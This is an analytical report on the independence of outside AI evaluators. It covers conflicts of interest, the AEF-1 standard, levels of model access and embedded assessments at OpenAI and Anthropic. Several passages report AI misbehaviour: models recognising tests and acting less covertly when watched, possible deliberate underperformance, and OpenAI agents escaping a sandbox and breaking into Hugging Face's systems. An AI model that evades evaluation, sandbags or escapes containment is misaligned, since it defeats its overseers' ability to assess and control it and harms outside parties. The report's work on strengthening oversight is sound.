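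The threat of a lawsuit may be weaker than it sounds. Eckstein and Shapira write that the outside firms that companies hire to help them comply with the law rarely face consequences when compliance fails. One obstacle to suing them is the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, which lets a court refuse to help a party that shares the blame. A company that broke the law may therefore be unable to sue the adviser who failed to catch the violation. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Shapira (2024) argues that courts should rethink how they apply this doctrine.

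### How well the comparison fits AI

Fabrication is probably less of a danger in AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat. Plants there could make an auditor's payment depend on the report's findings, whereas OpenAI says it never does this with its assessors. Many Gujarat auditors also charged too little to have done the work, while the better AI evaluators publish detailed results, including unwelcome ones such as SecureBio's on the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials shouldn't discount AI evaluation findings by the 29% figure from Gujarat or the 8% from factory audits.

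The direction of the bias does carry over to AI evaluation. In Gujarat and in the factories, inspectors reported fewer problems when the party they inspected paid them. So when a developer has chosen and paid an AI evaluator, a reassuring finding deserves more checking than an alarming one, because the evaluator had less to gain from raising an alarm.

Bias would also be harder to detect in AI evaluation. Gujarat's legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the engineers who did the back-checks used the same technology and procedures as the auditors. AI evaluators have no settled standard for how much help a model must give a would-be attacker before it counts as dangerous. They have to decide which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and how to describe a borderline result. An evaluator could favour the developer in each of these decisions without falsifying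 anything. If a second team got a different result, the evaluator could plausibly blame a difference in method.

In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, the legal scholar Lesley McAllister supports wider use of private auditors but recognizes this difficulty. According to Lawfare, she warns that third parties' decisions are more likely to be unreliable and inconsistent when there are no objective standards.

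Because there are few AI evaluators, a developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings has few competent alternatives, which should give evaluators some bargaining power. Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* lists competition among the conditions that make inspectors more lenient, so the shortage may also make evaluators less lenient. But there are few developers too, and an evaluator with only a few possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. Defenders of large accounting firms argue that those firms don't depend on any single client, and that argument is weaker for AI evaluators. When Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028, new firms may enter the market, which would make it easier for developers to shop around.

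Reputation also works only if mistakes come to light. Anyone can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, so a false claim about its safeguards could embarrass an evaluator within days, but a false claim about how a developer uses an unreleased model internally might never come out. The absence of a catastrophe also wouldn't show that an evaluator had judged a rare danger correctly. Officials can therefore rely more on reputation when outsiders will be able to check the finding. Fear of lawsuits adds little, since AI evaluators currently face little liability.

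Some AI evaluators, such as METR, take no fee from developers. The studies of Gujarat, bond ratings and factories all concern paid inspectors, so they can't show how an unpaid one would behave. An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. The findings about returning factory auditors and Moody's shareholders also suggest that familiarity and other ties can influence an inspector even without a fee from the inspected party.

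Governments could add to the pressure on evaluators. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on credit ratings has probably distorted the ratings more than who pays for them. When a rule gives a benefit to highly rated bonds, issuers and investors both have a reason to want high ratings. Fazeli draws a similar conclusion from the Egan-Jones upgrades. If governments began to skip their own tests whenever an outside evaluator found a model safe, a favourable finding would become more valuable to the developer, and previously reliable evaluators might come under more pressure. A government could counter this by repeating a random share of the tests without saying in advance which ones, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

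## Checking who pays the evaluator and what other ties exist

Pollution auditors, rating agencies and factory inspectors tended to go easier on whoever paid them. Before giving weight to an AI evaluation, an official should therefore find out who paid for it and what else connects the evaluator to the developer. Staff can have ties that their organisation does not. A nonprofit may refuse all money from developers and still assign a tester who owns shares in one, so the official also needs the names of the people who ran the tests and wrote the conclusions.

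### Fees and free computing

Officials can first ask whether the developer paid for the work and how much of the evaluator's income comes from that developer. A fee of $200,000 would hardly matter to a large consultancy, but a small research group that relied on it for half its budget might have to lay people off if the developer went elsewhere. The evaluator can state the developer's share of its income over the past year and list any further contracts under discussion.

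METR takes no payment from developers and is funded by philanthropy. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With this funding, METR could keep paying its staff if a developer stopped inviting it to do evaluations, but it would lose the access its work depends on.

Transluce is also unpaid for its six-week pilot inside OpenAI, which begins in early December 2026. Its staff will examine the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even without a fee.

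Under the same agreement, OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest. That screening shouldn't reassure a government much, because a developer has much more reason to worry about a tester with ties to a rival than about one who is too friendly to the developer itself.

Free computing deserves its own question because evaluators often leave it out when they describe themselves as unpaid. If the test uses all the computing, the developer has only supplied what the test needed, and the evaluator is no richer afterwards. Credits that the evaluator can use for other research are closer to income. METR's free tokens partly fit this description because they also support its research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic has also supplied equipment and workspace for six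 METR employees.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that measure, $1 million in grants leaves an evaluator freer than $1 million in model credits, even if both pay for the same tests.

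### Shares and donors

An evaluator that owns shares in the developer has an obvious conflict of interest, but shares can also connect an evaluator to the developer's competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He adds that readers can't tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

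A rival's stake could make an evaluator harsher than the evidence warrants. But OpenAI has also reportedly explored buying Goodfire, which could make Goodfire's owners reluctant to upset OpenAI. An official can't assume that these pressures cancel out, and would do better to ask Goodfire whether Anthropic still holds shares in the company, whether those shares come with a board seat, and whether anyone is discussing a sale.

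Donors raise a similar problem indirectly. Bak-Coleman's (2026) earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. He argues that many of its members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much research on AI risk. His second post adds a hypothetical example in which a wealthy man invests in an AI company while his charity funds the evaluator that tests its models. Even if he never spoke to the testers, they would know that his money funded their work and that he had invested in the company.

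For METR's $71 million, the relevant questions are who committed the money, how much each donor committed, and whether any of them own shares in a developer. A donor who owns Anthropic shares would lose money if a report damaged the company, while a donor who gives out of fear of AI might welcome an alarming report. Money from many donors, none of whom can influence a particular evaluation, is less worrying than money from a single donor.

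### Past jobs and job offers

People who have worked for a developer often make good evaluators because they know how its systems work and where its tests are weak. But they may also be judging former colleagues or their own earlier work. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and appears as a contributor on the system card for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him in a May 2026 report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman uses both cases to show that a check limited to current employment can miss ties like these. Neither case is evidence that the reports were biased.

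A former employee of a developer may still own its shares, so a departure date alone doesn't show that they are independent. The evaluator should say what each former employee did at the company, when they left and what shares or other interests they kept.

A job offer from the developer may influence a tester more than a past job there, because the developer can still withdraw the offer. One evaluator on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was discussing a job with Anthropic. Testers should tell their employer when such talks begin, and an official can ask whether anyone on the team has discussed a job with the developer since the work started.

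Evaluators also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. If METR and Transluce reached the same conclusion about a model, their agreement would still be useful, but a government shouldn't treat the two organisations as unconnected.

### Spouses, friends and a shared office

The public argument about evaluators' ties has mostly been about METR. In September 2026, Curi reported complaints about METR staff's links to effective altruism and about the Hugging Face investigator's marriage to Paul Christiano. METR's reply about when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation addresses only the board seat. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano founded, and became a separate organisation in December 2023.

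METR has said openly that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, a statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR also said that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

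AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small, which is a fair answer to a demand that evaluators have no friends in the industry. A company can replace an accounting firm that has a conflict of interest, but if METR withdrew from a difficult assessment, there might be nobody equally able to do it.

The answer is weaker as a defence of particular conflicts, because the shortage of experts doesn't prevent an evaluator from disclosing in a report where a staff member's spouse works, or from moving one person to another project. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators, which can make them less likely to grow too familiar with the developer over repeated assessments. In a small field, the same people might have to return after a year or two, but someone else would still get to look at the company in between.

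### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture, a global consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, although Anthropic may spend some of its share on things other than Accenture's fees. METR's commitments are much smaller, at $71 million.

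Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Pooled payment was part of the arrangement that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful.

The two companies already did a great deal of business together. Anthropic (2025) announced that they would form a joint business group focused on its AI model, Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The companies also planned to invest together in a centre inside Accenture for designing new products, called a Claude Center of Excellence. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, their colleagues could have trouble selling it.

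Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators four weeks after choosing Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise and independence, and defines independence as holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. The announcement names Accenture, METR and SecureBio among the evaluators Anthropic is working with.

Whether Accenture meets these criteria depends on how strictly one reads them. It meets the equity criterion if it owns no Anthropic shares. It has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic, so it may not be financially dependent. But a company can have a strong financial interest in a product without depending on it for survival, and Anthropic's criteria don't seem to cover that case. Operational dependence is harder to judge. Accenture uses Claude Code heavily in its own work, and METR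 uses free tokens from Anthropic, so a strict reading could exclude both.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter sets a clearer rule, that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. On any ordinary reading, Accenture doesn't meet this condition.

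Accenture still has some advantages as an evaluator. Anthropic points to Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which many research groups lack, and Accenture's staff may have fewer friendships with Anthropic's researchers than METR's staff do. White House officials who distrust the nonprofits for their social ties might find a consultancy more acceptable, but Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic. Officials considering Accenture's findings could ask whether the evaluators at Faculty report to anyone responsible for selling Claude, and whether their bonuses depend on those sales.

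Governments may also be Accenture's customers. Accenture helps governments deploy AI, and CIO&Leader's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Multi-Year Partnership* lists the public sector among the markets for which the two companies planned joint products. A ministry could therefore rely on Accenture's evaluation of Claude while buying a Claude-based system from Accenture. Whoever decides whether to rely on the evaluation should check the government's own contracts with the evaluator and, if possible, should not be responsible for the purchase. METR's government work creates a milder version of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute helps to fund METR, so the Institute's officials may be inclined to defend METR's findings, and METR may be slow to criticise the Institute's.

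These arrangements give each evaluator something different to lose:

| Evaluator | Source of money | Other support from developers | What a harsh report could cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Philanthropic donors | Free tokens, equipment and workspace | Future access and tokens |
| Transluce, in its OpenAI pilot | No payment from OpenAI | Computing, devices and workspace | The fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
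| Goodfire, as an assessor of OpenAI | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 | Depends on its agreement with OpenAI | A possible sale to OpenAI |
| Accenture, as an assessor of Anthropic | Direct funding from Anthropic, plus its own investment | Joint products and staff training | Its evaluation work and sales of Claude |

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite version 1, updated on 4 December 2025. Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi, who now work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, helped write the standard. They know the practical problems well, but they had a reason to write a standard that their own organisations could meet.

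The condition in Section 2.2 is that the developer (the "system provider") "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This would rule out an evaluator that the developer owns. An ordinary fee probably doesn't amount to control, so a paid evaluator can meet the condition.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Item 3 covers shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and item 5 covers staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. The standard also addresses shares held directly by a tester's spouse or equivalent partner.

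AEF-1 also sets conditions for the evaluation work itself, which Adan and colleagues summarise. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope, the methods and how they present the results, and be transparent about their methods.

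The AEF-1 standard ends with a checklist of questions for the evaluator to answer about an evaluation. METR included one in its May 2026 report, and Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The checklist is a convenient place for officials to start because different evaluators answer the same questions. But it covers only one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could answer every question well in five reports and still have become dependent on the developer over the years it spent writing them.

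### Criticism of AEF-1

Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about conflicts of interest in AI evaluation, published a detailed critique of the standard on 3 December 2026. He complains that the standard barely draws on the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and that roughly a third of its 39 references are self-citations. His more important objections are about ties that the checklist misses.

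The employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation. A tester who left the developer last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

This is his best objection, and the Forum could address it by adding a question or two. But it applies more to the checklist than to the standard as a whole. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose any relevant conflict, which would surely include talks about a job. METR did disclose the talks in its Anthropic assessment, even though it answered no to the checklist question on simultaneous employment. An official who reads only the checklist would miss that disclosure.

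Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching that section. Readers should still learn of any shares OpenAI held, because item 3 requires their disclosure. But OpenAI could exert control in other ways, such as through a large loan.

He thinks the standard is too lenient about family and friends. In his invented example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to start an evaluator and then tests the company's models. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal the sister's shares. He also argues that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't address an evaluator's hope of future access. That last problem would be hard for any standard to solve, because such a hope doesn't appear in any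 contract or share register.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, which led to his second post. The Forum's September letter had already gone further than AEF-1 in some respects. It calls on evaluators to reduce conflicts as well as disclose them, and it rules out other significant business with the developer. The letter also acknowledges that "far more work will be necessary". But its minimum conditions don't mention past jobs, relatives or donors either, so a government that wants to know about those will have to ask about them itself.

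### When disclosure is enough

Disclosure helps a reader who can tell which way a tie might influence the findings and can check them in some other way. It does nothing to change the tester's incentives. When a tie is strong and much of the work depends on the tester's judgement, the safer course is recusal, meaning that the person takes no part in the work. A government could divide the ties as follows:

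| Tie | When disclosure is enough | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The fee is fixed in advance and is a small part of the evaluator's income | Keep the government's own test |
| Free computing | The evaluator uses it only for this evaluation | Ask what it is worth and count it as income |
| Past job or consulting | The person did not work on the model or safeguard under test | Recusal from that part of the work |
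| Talks about a job | Never while the work continues | Recusal as soon as the talks begin |
| Tester's shares in the developer or a direct rival | Never | Sale of the shares, or recusal |
| Partner or close relative at the developer | The relative has no responsibility for the subject of the evaluation and owns no shares | Recusal |
| Friends or a shared office | Usually | New people for the next evaluation |
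| Donor who owns shares in a developer | The donor gives a small part of the funding and has no say in the work | Treat the donation like a fee from that developer |
| Other business with the developer | The business is minor | Keep the government's own test |

The rule on job talks is strict because it only requires one person to stop working on one evaluation. A ban on everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would exclude far more people in a field this small. Evaluators could instead disclose those jobs and bar former developer staff only from evaluating what they had worked on, which is close to the rule in California's AB 1405.

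Medicine has a useful compromise for people whose knowledge is hard to replace. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, a panel member with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. In the same way, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to a METR team how OpenAI's monitoring works, and others could judge whether it is good enough.

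Recusing individual testers doesn't resolve a conflict of interest that the whole organisation has. Accenture could remove every tester who had ever sold Claude and would still profit from Claude's success. A government can use such an evaluator's work to decide what to investigate, or compare it with its own results, but it shouldn't skip a test for a serious danger because the evaluator found nothing wrong.

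## Checking what access the developer gave and what it can withdraw

METR and Transluce can test an unreleased OpenAI model only if the company gives them access, even though they take no fee from it. This dependence causes two problems. The evaluator may have seen too little of the model or the company to support its conclusions. Or it may have seen enough but written a gentler report than the evidence warranted, because it hopes the company will give it access again. An official can look for the first problem by comparing the report's conclusions with the access the evaluator had. The second is hard to spot in a report, so the official has to consider how much the evaluator stood to lose.

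### How much the evaluator could see

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a common way of describing access. They consider separately what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has.

An evaluator with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as some of its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) or its log-probabilities (how likely each possible next word was). White-box access lets the evaluator examine all the internals and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further.

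Log-probabilities are useful because sampling can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 500 tries. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing that answer. If the answer is short, an evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate its probability directly.

The developer can also share information about the training data, the safeguards, its own test results and how it will deploy the model. Outside evaluators can look for gaps in the developer's tests if they know how it ran them. Otherwise, they may repeat the same tests and miss the same problems.

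Developers give evaluators anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. SecureBio had 18 days for GPT-6.2 Astra. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun the tests. They can also correct false alarms, since a hurried evaluator may overestimate a danger as well as miss one.

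Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it allows | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Basic assurance and a search for weaknesses | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Better-targeted tests that draw out more of the model's abilities | A significant jump in capability |
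| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels are a convenient shorthand, but they leave out which version of the model the evaluator tested, and an official needs to know that. SecureBio found the early version's low refusal rate because it could test GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's classifiers turned off. Such testing can still count as black-box access in this taxonomy. An evaluator who could examine a model's internals but had only the fully protected version might have missed the problem.

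It is therefore better to check whether the access was enough to support each conclusion than to look for a high level of access overall. AEF-1 similarly calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". To show that a released model refuses dangerous requests, an evaluator needs little more than the ability to send it prompts. To show that the model couldn't help someone build a weapon even if its safeguards failed, the evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, and enough time to find the most it can do. To show whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent inside the company, the evaluator has to examine the monitoring, because prompting the model can't test it.

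By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models and information that it intends to make public or that are ready for production. It provides more, such as a model that never refuses, when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. Because OpenAI decides what is necessary, an official should ask the evaluator what it requested but didn't get, as well as what it received.

A developer can have good reasons to refuse access. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several developers could reveal one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with tools already common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and secure reading rooms. But the evaluator's conclusion is weaker without the access, even when the refusal is justified.

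### Models that recognise a test

Deeper access has become more important because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better during a test than it would in ordinary use, an evaluator who sees only its answers may report that it is safe. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* argued that evaluators should now assume this always happens and affects every black-box result.

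The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, an earlier OpenAI model. They measured how often the model acted covertly before and after they edited its chain of thought. When they removed reasoning in which the model speculated that it was being tested, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the unedited test would have observed roughly half as many covert actions as occurred with that reasoning removed. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning.

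Reading the chain of thought helps, but a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in 0.8%. Using another method, which translates a model's internal states into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned a test.

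Developers can also partly suppress this awareness. Anthropic did so in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by damping the internal patterns associated with it, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also wants them to have access to raw chains of thought, activations and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as permission to fine-tune.

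Apollo Research would benefit from the access it recommends, and the o3 experiment concerned one model, so this evidence does not establish that test awareness distorts every black-box evaluation. The problem is most serious when evaluating a model's propensities, such as whether it will deceive its developer. It matters less for a test of virology knowledge, where a high score is alarming whether or not the model recognised the test. A low score is more ambiguous because the model might have underperformed on purpose. Still, the developer's own findings support Apollo Research's, so a government should be reluctant to skip its own test for scheming because a black-box evaluation found no scheming.

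The argument also affects what European officials can demand. The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what this means in practice. It also refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their three levels of access, which puts white-box access beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research thinks white-box access is already the state of the art for evaluating loss of control. If the EU AI Office agreed, a developer that offered only grey-box access for such an evaluation would fall short of that standard.

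Officials can ask whether the outside evaluator had the same tools as the developer's own testers. Apollo Research calls this access parity and would allow exceptions only when the developer can show that the tools are unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Officials can often make this comparison using the system card. If the card reports that internal tests used the model's activations and external tests didn't, they should ask why.

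### The fear of losing access

An evaluator with excellent access has more to lose by offending the developer. Here is an invented example. Suppose a developer invites an evaluator back each year with probability *p*, and the relationship ends for good the first time it doesn't. The chance of at least one more engagement is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on. The expected number of further engagements is therefore

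*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.9, the evaluator can expect nine more engagements. If it believes a harsh report would reduce *p* to 0.6, it would expect only 1.5 after publishing one. It would therefore lose 7.5 engagements on average, even though no money has changed hands. The developer doesn't need to make a threat, because the evaluator can work this out itself.

A further fall of the same size, from 0.6 to 0.3, would mean losing only about one engagement. Under these assumptions, an evaluator with a secure relationship has more to lose than one that already expects the developer to drop it. An organisation that a developer has invited back many times may be under the most pressure, even though an official may be inclined to trust it.

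Evaluators are less vulnerable if they work with several developers. An evaluator that works with four, each with a *p* of 0.9, expects 36 further engagements in all. If a harsh report reduced *p* to 0.6 at one of them, the evaluator would lose about a fifth of its expected work, whereas an evaluator with only that developer would lose five-sixths. This protection works only if the other developers don't react. Even if *p* fell only to 0.8 at each of the other three, the total would drop to 13.5.

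METR has some protection against a developer withdrawing access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. A developer that withdrew from a similar exercise would have to explain why its rivals had stayed in.

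Public funding can pay for work that doesn't need a developer's permission, such as testing released models, but it can't restore access that a developer has withdrawn.

Developers also have a reason not to drop a respected evaluator after a critical report, because it would look bad. To judge whether this is enough to deter them, an official could ask the evaluator how many developers it works with, whether any has stopped giving it access, and what it had published shortly before. A contract that guarantees access for several years would be more reassuring than a history of renewals.

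### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments are meant to give evaluators a much better view. Charnock and colleagues argued in September 2026 that assessors need to work inside a developer because many risks depend on how the company uses its models as well as on the models themselves. They recommend starting with three subjects:

- **Monitoring of internal agents:** whether the company's monitors cover the important activity, flag harmful behaviour and get someone to act on it.
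- **Security controls and permissions:** what stops an AI agent from doing harm, and whether the agent can get round it.
- **Alignment:** whether models deceive people or cheat on their tasks at any stage of training and use, and whether current methods of preventing this will work for more capable models.

They want these assessments to be continuous, with a separate investigation after any serious incident. They also want developers to grant every request for access or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

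Having evaluators work on site can make developers more willing to share information, because they can control what leaves the building. Evaluators can also follow up on unexpected results more easily by asking the person who built the system. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already host on-site inspectors. The inspectors in their American examples have legal powers, so a bank can't end an inspection because it dislikes the findings. But an AI developer that invites assessors voluntarily can decline to have them back.

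METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, involved one person for three weeks. The second came after OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days inside OpenAI in July and August investigating what the agents had done.

Charnock and colleagues describe serious limits on that investigation. The investigators couldn't query the model, so they couldn't test whether it would do the same thing again in a similar situation. They also couldn't directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Officials can use the investigation as evidence about the events in the records that METR and Redwood examined, but they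 should be cautious about any claim that the investigators found every important action.

Tests just before release would not have prevented the incident. Apollo Research argued in September that evaluators who saw only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to give evaluators access before something goes wrong. An evaluator who already knows the company's systems could also start an investigation sooner and spend less of a six-day visit learning where to look.

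After the details of the attack became public, the heads of both companies promised more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing embedded arrangement, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". But a salesperson may know nothing about a training run that a senior researcher can examine in detail, so an official should ask which employees a developer has in mind. Charnock and colleagues use a stricter standard, comparing evaluators' access with that of employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers.

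Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's programme on 16 November 2026. It named four assessors, each with a different job:

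| Assessor | Subject | Access or method |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Analysis of model internals with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions saved during training, records of the model's behaviour and of OpenAI's monitoring |
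| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of earlier runs |

Apollo Research has the most ambitious task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. The plan, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is for them to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

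Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but a government should treat it as expert help with OpenAI's internal testing unless Goodfire publishes its own assessment.

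METR will set its own priorities within the training run it and OpenAI have agreed on, and can run its own experiments. This freedom is valuable, but a finding about one run, even the largest, may not apply to the others.

Transluce has published the clearest terms. Its six-week pilot covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and its staff can read raw chains of thought and use some of their own tests. OpenAI approves the people who take part and decides on their requests for further access. Staff who disagree with a decision can take it to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce has said that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which should make its report easier for a government to use.

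Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations good choices, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling different commitments, made under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, however, wrote in a post quoted by NPR that the assessors were getting "deep access", including to some highly sensitive models and research tools. Both could be right, because an assessor can have deep access to a small part of a company.

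Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo Research complained publicly about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions continued.

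Chen's word "initial" matters because OpenAI had always planned the assessment in two stages and may still widen it. But if the scope stays as Meinke describes it, Apollo Research can't do what it set out to do. Evidence from one part of one model's training might bear on the claim about training, but it can't show whether models have misbehaved during internal use. In a memo, Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, similarly called the access insufficient to assess the claims. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

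Apollo Research's complaint is also some evidence that an evaluator will criticise a developer it still depends on for access. But Apollo Research has worked with all the major developers, and a smaller organisation with one client might have found it harder to speak out.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Assessors who see only documents and logs may miss problems that employees know about but nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

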